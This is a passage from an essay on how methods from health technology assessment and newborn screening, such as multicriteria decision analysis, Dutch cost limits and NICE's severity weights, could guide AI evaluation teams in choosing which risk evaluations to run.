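*Development of a Model for Quantitative Assessment of Newborn Screening in Japan* describes a new scoring model based on the paired comparisons of the analytic hierarchy process. Of the 143 respondents, 38% belonged to Japan's national society for newborn screening. Moyer and colleagues worried that specialists in the field would judge the evidence for screening more generously than outsiders.

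The American case shows what can go wrong with scoring, but published failures like it are a poor guide to how often scoring fails. Critics publish papers about a controversial list, while a committee whose points system works well has little reason to write about it.

### When an AI test is easy to build

AI evaluators could repeat the College's mistake with software that runs any set of questions on any model. Like a tandem mass spectrometer, the software makes each additional test easy to add, and a team that has it may start looking for risks that can be tested with questions.

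A points system can make this worse. Suppose the team in the worked example adds a fifth criterion, "runs on our existing software", and gives it a weight of 0.1, about the same as the College gave multiplex detection. The biology quiz gets 100 points on it and the cyberattack evaluation gets none. If the other weights shrink in proportion, the quiz rises from 72 points to 74.8 and the cyberattack evaluation falls from 68 to 61.2. The quiz's lead grows from 4 points to 13.6, even though its result still can't change any decision.

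The team should still count convenience, as a saving in staff time. Suppose each new set of questions takes one person-month and has a multiplied score of 0.03, while the cyberattack evaluation takes eight person-months and scores 0.154. If eight sets of questions would inform different decisions, their combined score would be 0.24, and building them would be a better use of the same eight person-months.

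The resources a test requires include those needed for follow-up. Mary Ann Baily and Thomas Murray of the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, made this point about newborn screening, where the price of the blood test can seem trivial compared with the cost of confirming diagnoses, treating children and collecting data. If each set of questions also takes two person-months of investigation when a model gets a worrying score, the team can complete only two sets in eight months, for a combined score of 0.06. The cyberattack evaluation is then the better choice, assuming its eight months already include any follow-up.

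The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of tests. If a team runs 50 tests on a harmless model and each has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. A company that sees alarms on almost every model may start to ignore them, including the real ones.

The Wisconsin babies show why a team should know what a high score would mean before adding a test. If nobody knows, the test may still be worth running as research. The President's Council recommended that states require newborn tests only for diseases that meet the traditional criteria, including an effective treatment, and study the others in voluntary pilot programmes. An AI team could likewise try an unproven test on a few models before a company uses it in release decisions.

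## Using criteria without a total score

The federal committee that took over newborn screening in America relied on evidence reviews and a decision matrix instead of points. AI evaluators could likewise keep their criteria without calculating a total score, either by setting out the proposals in a table and then discussing them or by applying a few simple rules.

### Three ways to use the same table

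The 2019 consensus statement *Multicriteria Decision Analysis to Support Health Technology Assessment Agencies*, by Baltussen, Marsh and 21 other specialists, distinguishes three kinds of MCDA. All three start by defining the decision, choosing the criteria and filling in a table called the performance matrix.

In qualitative MCDA, the committee discusses the table and judges each option as a whole. The table can contain numbers, such as deaths or costs, but nobody converts them into scores. Baltussen and colleagues classify the Thai project on health coverage as qualitative MCDA.

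Quantitative MCDA continues with scores, weights, totals and a sensitivity analysis. The committee then discusses the ranking and may change it.

In MCDA with decision rules, the committee uses simple rules to trade some criteria off against others, then discusses whatever the rules leave out. For example, the Dutch National Health Care Institute places diseases on a scale of severity from 0 to 1 and sets a different cost limit for each band:

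| Severity of the disease | Most a treatment may cost per QALY |
|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | €20,000 |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | €50,000 |
| Above 0.7 | €80,000 |

These limits act as weights, because the institute will pay up to four times as much for a QALY in the top band as in the bottom one. They also change abruptly between bands, so if new data moved a disease from 0.39 to 0.41, its limit would jump from €20,000 to €50,000.

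An AI team could write a similar rule about effort. It would divide the person-months an evaluation takes by the chance that the test is valid and its result changes a decision. With the workloads from the budget example, cyberattack assistance takes 8 / (0.6 × 0.4) = 33 person-months per useful result, manipulation 23 and emotional dependence 25. Suppose the team accepts up to 20 person-months per useful result for harms with a severity below 50, up to 30 for a severity of 50 to 75, and up to 40 above that. Cyberattack assistance and manipulation pass, and emotional dependence fails. The biology quiz would fail at any limit, since its result can't change a decision. The team would then discuss likelihood, which the rule leaves out, and might accept emotional dependence after all because it is the most likely of the harms.

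Baltussen and colleagues make five recommendations to HTA agencies:

1. Always discuss the options before making a recommendation, and report the considerations behind it.
2. Do at least a qualitative MCDA.
3. Consider quantitative MCDA, but keep cost and cost-effectiveness out of the total.
4. Consider decision rules, which can take account of opportunity cost but which researchers have not yet tested widely.
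5. Make sure that the weights or rules are legitimate and reflect what society wants.

Published studies mostly did not work this way. Of the 36 studies in the review, 35 were quantitative, and 25 of those double-counted at least one criterion. Only ten reported that anyone had discussed the results. The review covered only studies labelled as MCDA, so it probably missed many committees that simply work from a table.

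In three of those ten studies, discussion changed the ranking. In the other seven, people may have agreed with the model or just deferred to it. If they deferred, discussion would offer little protection against a result like the biology quiz.

### The case against scoring

DiStefano and Krubiner (2020), in *Beyond the numbers*, welcome most of these recommendations but object to the third. They "strongly caution against" quantitative MCDA because it may hide difficult trade-offs within and between criteria, which makes recommendations worse. They also object that it is hard to follow without technical training, which makes recommendations less transparent. They would rely mainly on discussion, with decision aids to show how much health other patients would lose.

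The worked example partly supports the first objection, because averaging the panel's weights hid a deep split over emotional dependence. But the scoring itself didn't hide the split, and might have revealed it more clearly than conversation would have.

Whether the second objection holds depends on the reader. An analyst can recalculate a ranking from published weights, while a patient would probably learn more from a paragraph of reasons. However, a committee can leave its real reasons out of that paragraph, and outsiders cannot check whether it has.

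Marsh and colleagues had earlier described a range of designs from pure discussion to pure calculation, and argued that no design can be identified as best in advance. In West Java, Indonesia, a panel of 23 people reviewed MCDA results for HIV/AIDS programmes and added other ethical considerations before setting priorities. Colombia used its total scores more directly in 2013, when it added 70 technologies to its health package, starting with those that scored best and stopping when the budget ran out.

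### What discussion hides

A panel that doesn't use scores still weights the criteria. Suppose a panel discusses the worked example and prefers emotional dependence to cyberattack assistance. Emotional dependence is 40 points lower on severity, but 10 points higher on likelihood, 40 higher on the chance of changing a decision and 20 higher on the chance of a valid test. If the panel's members add up considerations in their heads and care equally about the last three criteria, they have given severity less than 70/40 = 1.75 times the weight of each of the others. A member who thinks severity should count twice as much as each of the others should therefore have chosen cyberattack assistance, but may never notice the mistake.

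Discussion also favours people who are confident, senior or in charge of the money. Baltussen and colleagues warn that such people may dominate, especially where power is unequal, and they think explicit scores and weights reduce this risk. On an AI panel, the head of the cyber team could easily talk the others into a cyber evaluation.

Decisions are also harder to repeat. A committee may treat severity as decisive in March and barely mention it in October, and without a record nobody can tell whether its values changed or the proposals differed. Long lists make this worse because people have more to keep in mind. Four proposals and four criteria make a table of 16 entries, which a group can discuss in an afternoon, but 20 proposals and eight criteria make 160.

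These are good reasons to expect scores to help, but they don't show that scores lead to better decisions. Baltussen and colleagues checked whether studies followed good practice, not whether committees chose well. *HTA and MCDA solely or combined* (Castro, Moreno-Mattar and Rivillas, 2018) describes a 2013 exercise in which seven people from across Colombia's health sector acted as a decision-making committee and used 15 criteria to compare four treatments or services. They preferred this to the health ministry's existing ranking system, which included a written assessment and a budget analysis, but their preference doesn't show that it led to better decisions. Some of them were also unsure whether a cheaper treatment should get a high or a low score for its effect on the budget, so some scores may have been reversed.

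Less direct evidence suggests caution about unaided judgement. In Dawes's example, an equally weighted sum predicted students' grades much better than people did. When Baig and colleagues had safety researchers discuss research proposals in pairs, the researchers' overall agreement did not improve. Neither study compares similar committees choosing with and without scores. Evaluators could run that comparison cheaply by giving two panels the same proposals and asking only one to score them. Repeating this with new panels would show which method gives more stable choices.

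### How NICE rejected weights and then adopted one

England's NICE has tried for more than a decade to settle how far to rely on numbers. According to Baltussen and colleagues, most participants at a workshop it held in 2012 wanted its committees to remain flexible once they had agreed on a plausible cost per QALY. The vast majority advised against giving weights to other criteria.

In July 2013, the Department of Health asked NICE for a simple system of weights for the burden of illness and a way to count wider benefits to society (NICE, 2014). PharmaTimes' *NICE rejects "wider societal benefit" test for new drugs* (2014) reports that NICE rejected one way of counting these benefits the following January. That method would have measured how much people with a disease produce and consume, which would probably have favoured treatments for people of working age.

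NICE's own proposal, published in March 2014, used two measures of the health that a disease takes away. Proportional shortfall, the share of patients' remaining QALYs that they lose, would represent the burden of illness. Absolute shortfall, the number of QALYs they lose, would stand in for the wider effect on society. At most, the weights could make a QALY count 2.5 times. The consultation drew more than 900 comments from 121 organisations and individuals, and Raftery (2014), in *NICE and value-based pricing*, lists the answers:

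| Question | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does proportional shortfall reflect the burden of illness? | 33% | 39% | 28% |
| Is absolute shortfall a reasonable proxy for the effect on society? | 10% | 31% | 59% |
| Is 2.5 a reasonable maximum weight? | 12% | 13% | 73% |
| Should each factor have a separate weight? | 5% | 16% | 79% |
| Would decisions be more consistent, predictable and transparent? | 2% | 26% | 72% |

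The answers are less clear than they look. A respondent could reject 2.5 as too high or too low, and the Department of Health wanted 1.5 for most drugs. Industry and patient groups each made up about a third of the organisations that responded, and both had an interest in NICE approving more drugs.

In September 2014 NICE's board left its methods unchanged. According to a summary of the board paper on BMJ's website, there was support for counting the burden of illness but no consensus on how to measure or value it. NICE also argued that new methods alone wouldn't resolve complaints about access to drugs, because access depended on prices and on how companies and the health service shared the risks. It had therefore rejected a particular set of weights, but not the idea that severity should count.

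In 2022 NICE adopted a weight for severity after all, in place of an older rule that favoured life-extending drugs for people close to death. Wailoo (2024), in *A Guide to Calculating Severity Shortfall for NICE Evaluations*, explains the calculation. Suppose 20-year-olds could normally expect another 60 QALYs, but those with a certain disease can expect only 25. The absolute shortfall is 60 − 25 = 35 QALYs and the proportional shortfall is 35/60, or 0.58. NICE uses whichever measure gives the higher weight:

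| Weight on each QALY gained | Proportional shortfall | Absolute shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.85 | Below 12 |
| 1.2 | 0.85 to 0.95 | 12 to 18 |
| 1.7 | 0.95 or more | 18 or more |

A shortfall of 35 QALYs would get the top weight, but Wailoo leaves out discounting to keep the example simple. NICE discounts future health at 3.5% a year, which cuts the shortfall to about 13 QALYs and the weight to 1.2.

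Because the weight multiplies the health gain, a useless drug gets no credit, so the rule passes Morton's treacle test. A drug that costs an extra £48,000 and adds one QALY for patients in the top band costs about £28,000 per weighted QALY. NICE's current manual, updated in March 2026, gives a normal range of £25,000 to £35,000 with no automatic cut-off. Above £25,000, the committee must consider how certain the estimate is, which benefits the QALY misses and how the drug affects health inequalities. Above £35,000, it needs a stronger case as the cost rises. It must also explain its reasoning publicly.

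NICE wants its committees to see how much health other patients lose when the weight leads it to recommend a drug. At £35,000 per QALY, other patients lose 1.37 QALYs for each one this drug adds, but with the weight the gain counts as 1.7 QALYs, which is more than the loss. NICE may still recommend the drug despite the net loss of health, on the moral ground that health gains for severely ill people are worth more.

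A fixed weight hasn't ended disagreements. *Frequency and Acceptability of Severity Modifier in NICE Technology Appraisals* found 41 appraisals in which a company claimed extra weight for severity. In 15 of them, the group that assesses the evidence for NICE at least partly disagreed with the claim. NICE also checks that the new rule is about as generous overall as the old one. In a September 2024 board paper, NICE planned an investigation if the average weight fell below 1.10 for two quarters in a row.

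The level of the cost limit matters too. In September 2026 NICE approved the breast cancer drug Enhertu, which it had rejected two years earlier. IBTimes UK's *NHS Approves Breast Cancer Drug Rejected Two Years Ago* (2026) attributes the approval partly to a higher cost limit and partly to a new deal.

### The worked example without a total

An AI team could use the qualitative form with a table like this one. The descriptions are invented, and the percentages are the scores from before, read as chances:

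| Evaluation | Harm | Likelihood | Could a result change a decision? | Is a valid test possible within a year? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack assistance | Attacks shut down hospitals and power stations | 80% | Yes, the developer might delay a release (40%) | Yes, on a simulated network (60%) |
| Manipulation | A campaign swings an election | 60% | Yes, the developer might restrict political uses (70%) | Yes, with paid participants (50%) |
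| Emotional dependence | Many users withdraw from family and friends | 90% | Yes, the developer might redesign its chatbot (80%) | Yes, with several months of follow-up (80%) |
| Biology quiz | An engineered disease kills many people | 60% | No, every leading model already passes | Yes, the questions are easy to write (100%) |

The last two columns are minimum requirements. To meet the first, someone has to name a decision, the person who would make it and a plausible result that would change it. To meet the second, someone has to describe a test that would measure the right thing. The quiz fails the first requirement, so the team drops it without discussing how bad a biological attack would be. But a test with a 1% chance of changing a decision would meet that requirement, so the team still has to look at the percentages.

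The remaining three proposals each have some advantage over the others, so the team can't choose from the table alone. Some of the open questions are factual. The team can ask the developer whether it would delay a release because of a cyberattack test, and someone who has run laboratory studies of manipulation might know whether they reveal anything about a real election. The team also has to decide whether to spend its 16 person-months on emotional dependence alone or on the other two together.

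The hardest disagreement is about values. Someone who thinks a wave of cyberattacks on hospitals is far worse than widespread loneliness may prefer the cyberattack evaluation even though its result is half as likely to change a decision. Better evidence on either risk won't settle this disagreement, so the chair should separate it from the factual questions early.

To keep one person from dominating the discussion, members can write down their choice and main reason before the meeting, and the chair can read these out without names. The team can also multiply each risk's scores together afterwards as a check. If members favour cyberattack assistance after the discussion but emotional dependence has the higher product, they should be able to explain what the formula left out.

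The written reasons need to be specific enough for someone else to use. If the team chooses to evaluate emotional dependence first, it might write that the harm is less severe than a wave of cyberattacks but that the test result is twice as likely to change a decision. It could add that it would test for cyberattacks first if the developer promised to act on the result. Next year's team can then find out whether the developer made that promise, and decide whether the better chance of changing a decision still outweighs the lower severity. It could do neither if this year's team had written only "We judged emotional dependence most important."

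### Who should use which form

A small evaluation team with four or five proposals should probably start with the qualitative form. Its members can keep the whole table in mind, and they can use the time saved by not setting weights to find out who would act on each result.

A government institute may receive dozens of proposals and has to justify its choices to the public. Baltussen and colleagues think quantitative MCDA is especially useful for an agency with a backlog and few staff, as in Colombia, which had hundreds of technologies to assess. An institute could multiply scores to get a shortlist, discuss it, and publish its reasons whenever it departs from the ranking.

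Decision rules suit regulators best, because companies need to know in advance which tests regulators will demand, and regulators should treat similar companies alike. But the Dutch and English rules depend on the QALY, and AI regulators have no comparable unit. They could begin with yes-or-no rules, such as requiring an evaluation whenever a model could plausibly cause severe harm and the result could affect the model's release. They could then give written reasons for each exception. Companies will have an incentive to argue that their models fall just outside the rules, so regulators should have independent assessors check the evidence, as NICE does.
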